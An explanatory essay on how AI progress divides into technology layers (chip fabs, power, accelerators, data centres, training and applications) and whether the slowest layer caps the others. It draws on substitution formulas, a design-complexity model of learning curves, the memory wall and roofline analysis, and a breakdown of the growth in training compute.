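# Layers of technological progress in AI, and whether the slowest one caps the rest

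## How AI progress divides into layers, and what it means for one to cap another

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on a stack of other technologies. Factories make chips, power stations and grids supply electricity, and data centres bring the two together. Developers train models in the data centres, and other firms build products on the models. These technologies develop at very different speeds. A chip factory takes years to build, a training run takes months, and a software firm can change its product in a week. Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to combine these speeds, and the result depends heavily on whether the slowest technology eventually limits the rest to its own rate.

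A layer is a level of technology that improves at its own rate and depends on other levels, supports them, or both. Upstream layers supply the inputs of downstream layers, as chip factories supply data centres. A layer's speed can be described by its cycle time, which is how long it takes to produce its next version, and its growth rate, which is how much it improves in a year, whatever the cycle time. Forecasters usually write the growth rate as a multiple, so a layer that grows 1.5 times a year is 50% better after a year.

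The idea that fast layers rest on slow ones owes much to the American writer Stewart Brand, who published his "pace layers" in *The Clock of the Long Now* in 1999. The Long Now Foundation (2015) lists his six layers of civilisation, from fastest to slowest, as fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. Brand had already used a version for buildings, adapted from the architect Frank Duffy. In that version, furnishings change fastest, as *The Culture Layer* (jarango, 2021) explains. Brand's model was not based on measurements, and he called the diagram "a data free document", according to The Interval's *Pace Layers Thinking*.

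Murmann and Frenken (2006) give a more exact version of this idea in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*. Building on Tushman and Murmann's *Dominant Designs, Technology Cycles, and Organizational Outcomes*, they treat a product as a nested hierarchy of technology cycles. In each cycle, makers try out variants of a part and select one to keep. Parts that affect many of the product's functions are hard to change successfully, so they tend to stay the same while other parts change quickly. Murmann and Frenken add in passing that an industry making a stable part may still grow quickly, which matters a good deal for AI.

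### From chip factories to applications

The fabs, the factories that make chips, are furthest upstream. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the leading AI chips, now needs five to seven years to develop a new manufacturing process, build the capacity and reach high volume, its chairman C.C. Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab alone takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. TSMC develops several processes at once, so new ones arrive more often than every five to seven years. Its N2 process entered high-volume manufacturing at the end of 2025, and the successor, A14, should follow in 2028. TSMC expects A14 to fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area and to run 10 to 15% faster at the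 same power. With two to three years between the processes, density would grow about 6 to 8% a year.

Electricity is about as slow, for a wider range of reasons. In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) describes years-long bottlenecks to new data centres in gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines, as well as in memory chips and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit). currentclimatedp, in *The IEA Weighs in*, gives the agency's lead times as five years for a gas turbine, two to three for a transformer and one to two for high-end memory. New transmission lines can take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to an earlier IEA estimate.

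American power plants also face a queue to connect to the grid. The typical project that began commercial operation in 2024 had requested its connection 55 months earlier, according to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025). The next edition puts the wait above five years in the regions with data, the American Public Power Association reports. About 8,200 projects were in the queue at the end of 2025, according to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2026), though developers withdraw most requests before building anything. Meanwhile, data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while overall electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

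Accelerators are the chips, mostly Nvidia's, that do the arithmetic for AI. *Chip performance per dollar*, by the research institute Epoch AI, divides the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. This ratio grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. It grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The first Blackwell chip in the sales data, the GB200, appears at the end of 2024, at least seven quarters after the H100, and an improved version followed half a year later. The performance figures are peak values from specification sheets, and a real workload may gain more or less. Still, 49% is far above what a process step like the one from N2 to A14 would deliver, so most of the gain probably comes from chip design, size and packaging.

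A data centre of one gigawatt, enough power for roughly a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Across the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years, though the 1-year figure is xAI's projection for its own site. Epoch AI dates these milestones from satellite images, permits and company statements. These arrive irregularly, so a site may have reached a milestone some time before the records show it.

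The next layers after the data centre are training runs, the long computations that produce a model; post-training, the further training that turns the raw model into a useful assistant or a better reasoner; and finally applications. Cycle times for these layers are rougher estimates. dbreunig's *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* sorts the AI ecosystem into fourteen pace layers on a scale from days to decades. Prompts, tools and agent applications change fastest, followed by models, then training methods, then chip design, with fabs, data centres and energy production near the slow end. This ordering is one observer's judgement and includes no measured durations.

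Growth rates are easier to find. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Post-training has no separate rate, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark results, gives some indication of its effect. The top score on the index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. For application developers, price may matter most. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

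| Layer | Cycle time | Growth rate | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | 5 to 7 years from development to volume; a new process every 2 to 3 years | Circuit density: about 1.06 to 1.08 times a year, N2 to A14 | TSMC |
| Power supply | 2 to 3 years (transformers) to 4 to 8 years (transmission lines) | Electricity use by data centres: 1.17 times in 2025 | currentclimatedp, IEA, IEA |
| Accelerators | About 2 years between generations, with an update in between | Performance per dollar: 1.49 times a year | Epoch AI |
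| Data centres | 1 to 3.6 years to one gigawatt | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter: 2.5 times a year | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
| Training runs | Months (rough) | Training compute: 5 times a year | dbreunig, Epoch AI |
| Post-training | Months (rough) | No separate measure | dbreunig |
| Applications | Days to months (rough) | Price of a given model performance: falls 5 to 10 times a year | dbreunig, *The Price of Progress* |

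The figures in the growth column don't all measure the same kind of growth. Density and performance per dollar measure how much better each unit gets, while electricity, chips sold and training compute measure quantity, which can grow because somebody buys more of the same thing. *The Price of Progress* attributes the falling price of model performance to better algorithms, better hardware and market forces, so part of that growth comes from upstream.

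### Long cycles and fast growth

A layer with a shorter cycle time does not necessarily improve faster. If a new version arrives every T years and is m times as good as the last, the layer improves by a factor of m^(1/T) a year, so a large m can outweigh a long T. On Epoch AI's figures, a buyer who moved from the H100 in early 2023 to the GB200 in late 2024 waited seven quarters and got about 2.15 times the performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.55 a year. A hypothetical application that improves by 0.1% every week would improve by a factor of about 1.05 a year.

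Quantity can also grow quickly when each unit takes a long time to build. In the 2.1 years it takes to build a one-gigawatt site, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises nearly sevenfold at the current rate. The industry keeps up by building many sites at once and starting more every year. If construction starts double every year and each site takes three years, completions also double every year. Completions in a given year are only an eighth of that year's starts, but a constant delay doesn't change the growth rate.

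The delay causes shortages when demand starts growing faster. If orders suddenly begin to quadruple every year, completions will only double each year for three more years, since every site that opens in that time was already under way. The shortages of 2026 look much like this. When an analyst asked in April how long chip supply would lag demand, TSMC's chairman cited the time it takes to build a fab and said he expected capacity to stay very tight. The IEA has kept its central outlook for data centres' electricity demand to 2030 close to its 2025 outlook, despite a surge in spending, because of bottlenecks in the supply of energy and technology. Both are good evidence of a lag, but they don't establish how fast fabs or grids could grow once investment has had time to take effect.

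Forecasters describe the long-run growth of a layer with two kinds of regularity, one based on time and the other on cumulative production. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. In a learning curve, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. The cost is c = c₁ · x^(−b), where x is cumulative production, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b sets the steepness. With b at 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

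While production grows steadily, a learning curve and a calendar law are hard to tell apart, because cost falls steadily with time under both. Their forecasts differ when production speeds up. If cumulative production on the 20% curve starts doubling every year instead of every two years, the annual fall in cost goes from about 11% to 20%, whereas a strict calendar law would predict no change. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* surveys a decade of statistical work on forecasting with such curves. The difference matters for AI because demand for AI can speed up an upstream layer that follows a learning curve, but not one that follows the calendar.

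### Caps, proportional dependence and independence

A slow layer caps a faster one when the faster layer's useful growth falls, in the long run, to the slow layer's rate. Programmers may keep improving software at any speed, but if each improvement needs chips that nobody has made yet, users get only as much growth as the chips allow.

In proportional dependence, a weaker form, the downstream layer grows at a fixed multiple of the upstream rate, with both measured in doublings per year, and the multiple can exceed one. For example, halving the width of every transistor lets four times as many fit into the same area, so each doubling in fineness brings two doublings in density. As long as fineness improves by a factor of 1.3 each year, density grows by a factor of 1.69. An upstream slowdown slows the downstream layer in proportion but does not force it down to the upstream rate.

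When two layers are independent, a change in one doesn't affect the growth of the other. For example, a developer who finds a better prompt for a model already in use benefits whether or not a new chip factory opens that year.

Steady trends are not enough to determine which relation holds. If an upstream layer grows by a factor of 1.3 a year and a downstream layer by a factor of 1.69, the downstream layer could depend proportionally on the upstream one, be independent of it, or be subject to a cap that does not yet bind. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a change in the upstream trend, and most of the trends in the table cover too few years to contain a clear one. Forecasters therefore have to assume a relation or argue for one from how the technology works.

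Economists, who apply it to whole economies as well as single products, have a formula that makes the assumption explicit: the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. For an upstream layer U and a downstream layer D, both set to 1 at the start, it reads:

Y = [a · U^ρ + (1 − a) · D^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is their combined output and a is the weight of the upstream layer, between 0 and 1. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If one input's price rises by 1% relative to the other's, a buyer minimizing the cost of the same output reduces the quantity of that input relative to the other by about σ%. Left and right shoes have a σ of 0 because a spare left shoe is worth nothing. When σ is 0, the formula reduces to whichever input is scarcer. Inputs with a σ below 1 are complements, and those with a σ above 1 are substitutes.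 At exactly 1, the formula becomes a weighted product, U^a · D^(1−a).

Take equal weights, an upstream layer that grows 1.3 times a year and a downstream layer that grows 3 times. After five years the first stands at 3.7 and the second at 243. Their combined output depends almost entirely on σ:

| σ | Output after five years | Growth in the fifth year | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 1.30 times | 1.3 times |
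| 0.5 | 7.3 | 1.33 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 30 | 1.97 times | 1.97 times |
| 2 | 77 | 2.68 times | 3 times |

Only the first two rows end up at the slow rate, because ρ is negative in them. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula adds the inverses of the two layers, 1/3.7 and 1/243. The fast layer's inverse is tiny and keeps shrinking, so the slow layer's term makes up almost all of the sum. Output approaches twice the slow layer's level and then grows only as fast as that layer does. When σ is 0, the slow layer sets output directly from the start.

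At σ = 2, ρ is positive and the fast layer's term comes to dominate. After five years, a 1% improvement in the slow layer raises output by more than 0.98% if σ = 0.5, but by about 0.11% if σ = 2. If σ is exactly 1, the increase stays at 0.5%, so output keeps growing at the geometric mean of the two rates.

The cap takes time to appear even at σ = 0.5. Output grows 1.81 times in the first year, then 1.57, 1.43, 1.36 and 1.33, so an observer with two years of data would see rapid progress. A smaller weight on the slow layer delays the cap's effect. With a tenth of the weight on that layer, output reaches about 33 after five years and is still growing 1.5 times annually, although the long-run rate remains 1.3. Once the cap binds, speeding up the fast layer adds very little. With equal weights, raising downstream growth from 3 to 10 times a year would increase output after five years only from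 7.3 to 7.4, while raising the upstream rate from 1.3 to 1.5 would double that output.

The formula holds σ constant, which is a weakness because substitution usually gets easier with time. Engineers who cannot do without a scarce part this month may be able to design around it in three years. A value of σ estimated from a short shortage would therefore exaggerate the cap.

### Four questions for any pair of layers

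In computing hardware, adding more units has so far made up for slow improvement in each one. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center* reports an Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers, whose performance doubled every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year, which together make about 2.6. But the purchases have to keep growing. At 1.6 times a year, a buyer needs ten times as many chips after five years, and the money and electricity to buy and run them. This growth also strains other layers. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. The agency expects a further fourfold rise by 2027, which will strain the supply of transformers and power electronics.

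If the slow input can't be increased, another may replace it. In the formula, σ measures how easily one input can replace another, which in practice varies from case to case. TSMC is converting equipment from its older 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips, and Wei said in July that he would welcome a rival's packaging technology because it would ease demand for TSMC's own. Grid power is harder to replace. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of generation at data-centre sites to get around the grid, but currentclimatedp notes that only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction. The IEA also warns that on-site generation could bring lower reliability, fuel bottlenecks and higher costs.

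A slow layer may also have slack, in which case its speed doesn't matter for now, so one has to ask whether its limit currently binds. In July 2026 the evidence pointed to packaging, which TSMC's chairman said was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Three months earlier, an analyst on the company's call had said that customers were naming wafers, the discs of silicon from which chips are made, as their biggest constraint. Packaging and wafers may well both have been short throughout. But when inputs are strict complements, only the scarcest limits output at any moment, and relieving it makes the next scarcest the limit. The layer that binds in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to the one that will bind in 2030.

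The example above took both growth rates as given, but the fast layer may speed up the slow one by supplying it with money and tools. dbreunig argues that AI investment has moved data centres from a timescale of decades to one of years, and xAI's twelve-month projection fits that claim. Fabs and grids have responded less. TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, but its chairman insisted on the same call that there were no shortcuts. In the United States, the wait between a power plant's connection request and its operation grew from 22 months in 2008 to 36 in 2015 and 55 in 2024, according to Berkeley Lab. AI might help more directly by improving how engineers plan and run the power system, but Enlit reports that the energy sector is not yet taking full advantage of it because it lacks digital skills and data.

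## Machines whose parts improve at different speeds

A single machine is the smallest case of the layer problem. Its parts depend on one another, engineers improve some faster than others, and the buyer pays for all of them. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009; final version in *PNAS*, 2011), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues worked out what this implies for the cost of the whole machine. They wanted to explain why the cost of so many technologies follows a learning curve, and why some curves are much steeper than others.

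### An attempt at an improvement

In their model, a design consists of n parts, and its cost is the sum of the parts' costs. Changing one part can force changes in others. A new phone battery, for example, might need a new case and a new charging circuit. A part's connectivity, d, is the number of parts affected when it changes, including the part itself, so d is 3 for the battery.

Each attempt at an improvement has four steps:

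1. Pick a part at random.
2. Look up which parts a change to it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for every part in that group.
4. Keep all the new costs if their sum is lower than the group's old sum, and otherwise discard them all.

The last step matters most. An excellent battery fails if the case it requires costs more than the battery saves.

The random draw has one setting, γ (gamma), which controls how rare cheap versions of a part are. The chance of drawing a cost below some low value c is proportional to c^γ. At γ = 1, every cost between zero and the maximum is equally likely. At γ = 2, halving c makes a draw below it a quarter as likely.

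For a machine with only one part and γ equal to 1, the average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), a result that goes back to earlier work by the economist John Muth. If the part now costs c, a new attempt beats it with probability c, so at a cost of 0.01 only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. A successful attempt lands on average at half the old cost, which means the next success takes about twice as long to come. The result is a learning curve with an exponent b of 1, on which cost halves whenever the number of attempts doubles, a rate that real technologies rarely match.

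Connectivity slows the process down. When a change affects d parts, all d new costs have to be low at the same time, and the chance of that shrinks much faster as the design gets cheaper. If every part has the same connectivity, McNerney and colleagues found that after many attempts

cost ∝ t^(−b), where b = 1/(γd)

With γ = 1 and d = 3, the exponent is 1/3, and each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 21%, close to the 20% that studies of learning curves often report. Halving the cost takes twice as many attempts when d is 1, eight times as many when d is 3 and sixteen times as many when d is 4. The number of parts doesn't affect the exponent, though a design with more parts takes longer to start following the curve. In simulations with 10 and 30 parts, the exponent matched the prediction, but the formula somewhat overestimated the level of cost.

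### Why the slowest part sets the rate

In most real designs some parts affect many others and some affect almost none. A part can then get cheaper in two ways. Engineers can pick the part itself, or they can pick another part whose changes affect it. The easiest way is through whichever of these has the lowest connectivity, since that attempt needs the fewest lucky draws at once. McNerney and colleagues call this lowest connectivity d_min, and each part has its own. The long-run rate for the whole machine depends on the part with the highest d_min:

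d* = the maximum, over all parts, of d_min, and b = 1/(γd*)

d* is called the design complexity. A part is a bottleneck if every way of improving it disturbs many other parts. A part that affects many others isn't necessarily a bottleneck, because it may also improve when somebody changes a simpler part connected to it.

The maximum appears in the formula because costs add up. Suppose a machine has two parts that cost the same at the start, with γ = 1. One has a d_min of 2 and so an exponent of 1/2, and the other has a d_min of 4 and an exponent of 1/4. Ignoring constants, their costs fall like this:

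| Attempts | Part with exponent 1/2 | Part with exponent 1/4 | Slower part's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 97% |

After 10,000 attempts, the faster part costs a hundredth of its original cost and the slower part a tenth. Making the faster part free at that point would cut the machine's cost by only 9%. After that, the total falls at almost exactly the slower part's rate. The arithmetic is the same as in the formula for combined output with σ = 0.5, where each part's level is the inverse of its cost. Adding up costs is therefore enough for the slower part to cap the machine's progress.

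The slowest part caps the exponent of the learning curve, which determines how fast the machine's cost falls with cumulative attempts. Progress per year also depends on how quickly those attempts accumulate, so for a given exponent, it is proportional to the growth of engineering effort.

Progress on such a machine is also uneven. For the part with a d_min of 4, every tenfold fall in cost makes a success 10,000 times rarer, compared with 100 times for the part with a d_min of 2. But a success on the slow part is large. With γ = 1 and four parts in the group, the slow part's cost falls on average to about a fifth of the group's previous cost. The other three parts may get more expensive in the same draw, but they have easier ways to improve, so their costs soon fall again. The total cost therefore stays flat for long stretches, with a few steep drops.

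McNerney and colleagues simulated 50,000 histories for each of three designs with seven parts. When four parts tied for slowest, their lucky breaks averaged out and cost fell steadily. The histories differed widely when one part was much slower than the rest, and the luckier ones took a long time to settle at the long-run rate. After a big drop in the slow part's cost, the next-slowest part matters for a while, and progress speeds up. Any real technology has only one history, so an analyst could easily mistake such a period for a new trend.

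### How well the assumptions hold

Solar power seems to be an example of a slowly improving part coming to dominate the total cost. The cost of installing a solar system has fallen by more than 99% since 1980, according to MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*. The soft costs of design and installation now make up 35 to 64% of what remains. *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* (Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2023) found that the practices behind these costs, such as permitting and system design, improved more slowly than hardware and spread less readily between countries.

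The same study also shows that improving the fast part can lower the cost of the slow one. Solar modules doubled in efficiency between 1980 and 2017, which cut the cost of a whole system by 17%, and about 40% of that saving came from lower soft costs, presumably because installers put up fewer panels when each one produces more. A forecaster who extrapolated the two parts separately and added the results would therefore put the cap on progress too low. McNerney and colleagues limit their result to measures of performance that add up across parts. If the parts' levels multiplied instead, the slow part would not cap the gains from improving the fast one.

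Blind search is the least realistic assumption. McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better by drawing on science and earlier designs, and that attempts which start from the current design might change the predictions. Knowing which part is the bottleneck gives only a one-time saving. In a design with seven parts, engineers who worked only on a slow part with a d_min of 4 would make seven times as many attempts on it, which would lower its cost by almost 40% but leave the exponent at 1/4. Knowing which changes are likely to work could help far more. If a good engineer could always find a 1% saving with the same effort, cost would fall exponentially with the number of attempts. But a part where savings were harder to find would still end up dominating the total cost.

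The model also assumes a fixed design, while engineers often make progress by changing how the parts connect. If a standard connector meant that changing the slow part affected only one other part instead of three, its d_min would drop from 4 to 2 and its exponent would double. The economist Koen Frenken, who worked with Murmann on the related idea of nested technology cycles, told MIT News in 2011 that this is why part of research budgets should go to simplifying existing technologies.

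This is hard to test on real technologies. Researchers can't count attempts directly, so they use production, spending or time instead. γ is hard to measure on its own, and the connectivity of a car depends on whether the analyst lists its systems or its screws. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, made the first empirical test, on 27 technologies that improve by between 3 and 65% a year. They could find a published map of the connections between parts for only one technology whose rate of improvement they knew, so they used patents instead. They read 60 patents to find words that signal a conflict between parts, such as "prevent" and "overcome", then counted six such words in about 100 of the most-cited patents for each technology.

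Technologies with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56 (p = 0.002), which accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. The correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random subsets of 14 technologies. Basnet and Magee attribute part of the remaining variation to noise in the word counts and part to how strongly each technology's performance responds to changes in size, a factor from the theory in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). Patents may also mention more problems in fields where progress is hard for other reasons.

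The test supports the general claim that heavily connected designs improve slowly. It provides little evidence about bottlenecks, because the word count reflects a technology's average connectivity rather than that of its worst part. For forecasting alone, the most accurate indicator by far is how central a technology's patents are in the network of patent citations, according to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020).

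### Processors and memory

Computer chips contain a pair of parts whose growth rates researchers have measured for decades. The processor does arithmetic, and the memory holds the numbers and sends them to the processor. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that arrives per second. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, fitted trends to about 20 years of server hardware:

| | Growth every two years | Growth per year | Growth over 20 years |
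|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 3.0 times | 1.73 times | 60,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 1.26 times | 100 times |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 times | 1.18 times | 30 times |

William Wulf and Sally McKee had predicted this consequence in 1995 and called it the memory wall. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in a small, fast store next to the arithmetic units and fetches the rest from main memory. Once a fetch takes more than five processor cycles, memory alone determines how long the work takes, so a faster processor doesn't help.

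AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Ma and Patterson (2026) list six generations of HBM in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. The bandwidth of one stack grew from 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026, or about 1.24 times a year, which is close to the older trend. They expect arithmetic speed to keep growing faster than memory bandwidth.

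The most recent chips complicate that forecast. Nvidia's H100 does 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026). *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives 2,250 trillion operations and 8 trillion bytes a second for the newer B200. Arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 2.3 from the H100 to the B200 and bandwidth by a factor of 2.4, so the gap closed slightly, partly because Nvidia went from five stacks of memory to eight. Adding stacks is expensive, though. Ma and Patterson report that a unit of HBM bandwidth cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, even before the memory-chip shortage of 2026, while the price of bandwidth from ordinary memory more than halved between 2022 and 2025.

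### The roofline rule

Whether slow memory matters depends on how much arithmetic a program does with each byte it reads. Samuel Williams and colleagues turned this into a simple rule in 2009, which programmers still use, for instance through OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*:

speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

A graph of speed against operations per byte climbs and then goes flat. It flattens where operations per byte equal peak arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth, which for the B200 is 2,250/8, or about 281. Programs that do fewer operations per byte than this are memory-bound, and programs that do more are arithmetic-bound. The graph corresponds to the case where σ is 0 in the formula for combined output.

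A language model works on both sides of the corner. It first reads the user's prompt, processing all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, which is called prefill. Then it writes its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. For example, a model might have 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make it up), each stored in two bytes.

When decoding for a single user, the chip reads all 16 gigabytes of parameters for every token and does two operations with each two-byte parameter, a multiplication and an addition. That is one operation per byte, so a chip that reads 8 terabytes a second can do only 8 trillion operations a second, or 0.36% of its peak. Reading the parameters takes 2 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic would take only 0.007 milliseconds at peak speed, so the user gets at most 500 tokens a second.

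In prefill with a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the chip can read each parameter once and use it 2,000 times, which works out to about 2,000 operations per byte. Memory could then support 16,000 trillion operations a second, but the processor can do only 2,250 trillion, so the whole prompt takes about 14 milliseconds, or 0.007 milliseconds per token. The same chip running the same model therefore processes a token 281 times faster when reading than when writing. Real programs fall short of both the memory and processor limits. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* bases its B200 estimates on 40% of peak arithmetic speed for some parts of the model and 70% of peak bandwidth for others.

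Measurements and more detailed models agree with the rule. Gholami and colleagues ran two models of similar size on an Intel processor: BERT-Base, which processes its text in parallel, and GPT-2, which writes one token at a time. GPT-2 took much longer, although the total arithmetic was about the same. *MLSYSIM* (2026) calculates that 10% more bandwidth would cut an 8-billion-parameter model's time per token by 8.8% in single-user decoding, while 10% more peak arithmetic would not change it. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) varied the clock speed of Nvidia's H200. The matrix calculations that take up most of the time slowed down with the clock in prefill, but in decoding they were limited by memory at any clock speed.

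Memory therefore caps how fast a model can answer a single user. Over the past two decades, it would have limited yearly improvement to 1.26-fold, even though arithmetic improved 1.73-fold a year. Memory has slack in prefill and in training, which both handle many tokens at once. But if the historical rates resumed, the corner of the roof would move from 281 to 1,000 operations per byte in about four years, and prefill for prompts of fewer than 1,000 tokens would become memory-bound too. Developers have meanwhile shifted work towards decoding, the stage that memory limits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that reasoning models add to decoding by writing long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

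### Ways to move the limit

The easiest remedy is batching, in which the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for many users. With 64 users, it does 64 operations per byte instead of 1, which raises the speed it can reach from 8 trillion to 512 trillion operations a second. At about 281 users, the B200 would reach its arithmetic limit.

That calculation leaves out the KV cache, the model's stored record of the conversation so far, which the chip also has to read for every new token. Each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per token. For Llama-3-70B, which has 140 gigabytes of parameters, Singh puts the cache of a 128,000-token conversation at 42 gigabytes. The chip therefore reads 182 gigabytes per token for a lone user. With ten such users in a batch, this falls to 56 gigabytes per token, but no number of users can bring it below 42. Batching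 can therefore speed up these long conversations by a factor of 4.3 at most, compared with hundreds for short ones. As the batch grows, the cache comes to dominate the total data read, just as the part of a machine that doesn't get cheaper comes to dominate its total cost.

Storing numbers less precisely helps with both kinds of data. At 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, the chip reads a quarter as many bytes and can decode up to four times as fast. Gholami and colleagues write that developers can reduce finished models to 4 bits with little loss of accuracy, but that going lower is much harder. Singh reports a similar threshold for the cache, below which simple methods quickly lose quality. Developers can therefore lower precision only a few times. At the historical rates, a fourfold reduction offsets about four and a half years of divergence between arithmetic and memory. Lower precision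 can also widen the gap, because processors do low-precision arithmetic faster. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32 to 16 bits with a more than tenfold increase in the arithmetic that hardware can do.

Developers can also redesign the model. Llama-3-70B shares each set of stored values among eight of the units that read them, which shrinks the cache eightfold. DeepSeek-V2 compresses the values further and needs about 69,000 bytes per token of conversation, compared with about 328,000 for Llama-3-70B. In both models the cache still grows in proportion to conversation length, so conversations five times as long would use up the difference. A more radical option is a diffusion model, which produces all its tokens together and refines them in several passes. Ma and Patterson note that this increases only the demand for arithmetic, which is relatively easy to supply.

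Chip designers also choose the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. Nvidia designed the H20-3e around export restrictions, giving it about a seventh of the H800's arithmetic capacity but more memory bandwidth. According to *GQLA* (2026), arithmetic becomes the limit on the H20-3e above about 31 operations per byte, compared with 295 on the H800. A program that suits the H800 would therefore be limited by arithmetic on the H20-3e and leave some of its memory bandwidth unused. Cerebras and Groq went further and tried to keep everything in fast memory on the processor chip, but language models outgrew it, and both companies later had to add external memory.

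Ma and Patterson prefer to bring memory and processor closer together, by stacking them vertically or by putting small processors next to the memory. They estimate that processing near memory provides two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Stacked chips are harder to cool, so their suggestions include running the arithmetic units more slowly, since decoding leaves most of the units' capacity unused.

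## Computing power that grows faster than chips improve

Slowly improving memory limits a single chip far more than it limits the industry that buys chips. The bandwidth of one stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grows by a factor of about 1.24 a year, but the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The total grew faster because buyers acquired many more chips, each with more memory. Training compute has grown faster than chips have improved in much the same way, and it can keep doing so as long as somebody pays for the extra chips and the supply chain can deliver them.

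### Three sources of growth

The compute of a training run is a product of three quantities:

training compute = price-performance × hardware value × run length

A training run's compute is the product of price-performance (the operations per second that a dollar of chips provides), the cost of the chips, and the length of the run, so their yearly growth factors multiply. Epoch AI estimates that since 2020 training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year and run length by a factor of about 1.4, while price-performance has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The cost of the chips must then have grown by a factor of 5/(1.49 × 1.4), or about 2.4, a year.

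| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.49 times | 7 times |
| Hardware value | 2.4 times | 79 times |
| Run length | 1.4 times | 5 times |
| Training compute | 5 times | 3,125 times |

Using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. If hardware spending grows 2.4 times a year and training time grows 1.4 times, the cost of a run should therefore grow about 3.4 times a year. Epoch AI's separate estimate of training costs has them growing 3.5 times a year. The agreement is rough, because the trends cover different periods. With an older estimate that price-performance improves 1.35 times a year, hardware spending would have grown 2.6 times a year.

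Slow gains in price-performance therefore haven't capped training compute. When the parts of a machine run one after another, their times add up, and the slowest part comes to dominate the total. The factors that determine training compute multiply instead, so a developer who spends twice as much gets twice the compute from chips that are no better. If budgets and run lengths had stayed fixed, training compute would have grown about sevenfold in five years.

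In an older breakdown by Epoch AI, starting in 2018, the speed of each chip grew 1.41 times a year, the number of chips 1.69 times and the length of training runs 1.53 times. Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute. They will probably stop contributing first, since Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. If the other two factors in the table kept growing at the same rate, training compute would then grow 3.6 times a year.

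Price-performance has grown at a similar rate over a longer period. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar has therefore grown 37-fold, or by a factor of about 1.49 a year.

Performance per dollar depends partly on the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average chip sold at the end of 2025. Part of that advantage is because Epoch AI counts the TPU's cost as what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. A shortage that lets sellers raise prices can therefore slow the growth of performance per dollar even if chips improve as fast as before.

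### One training run and the world's stock of chips

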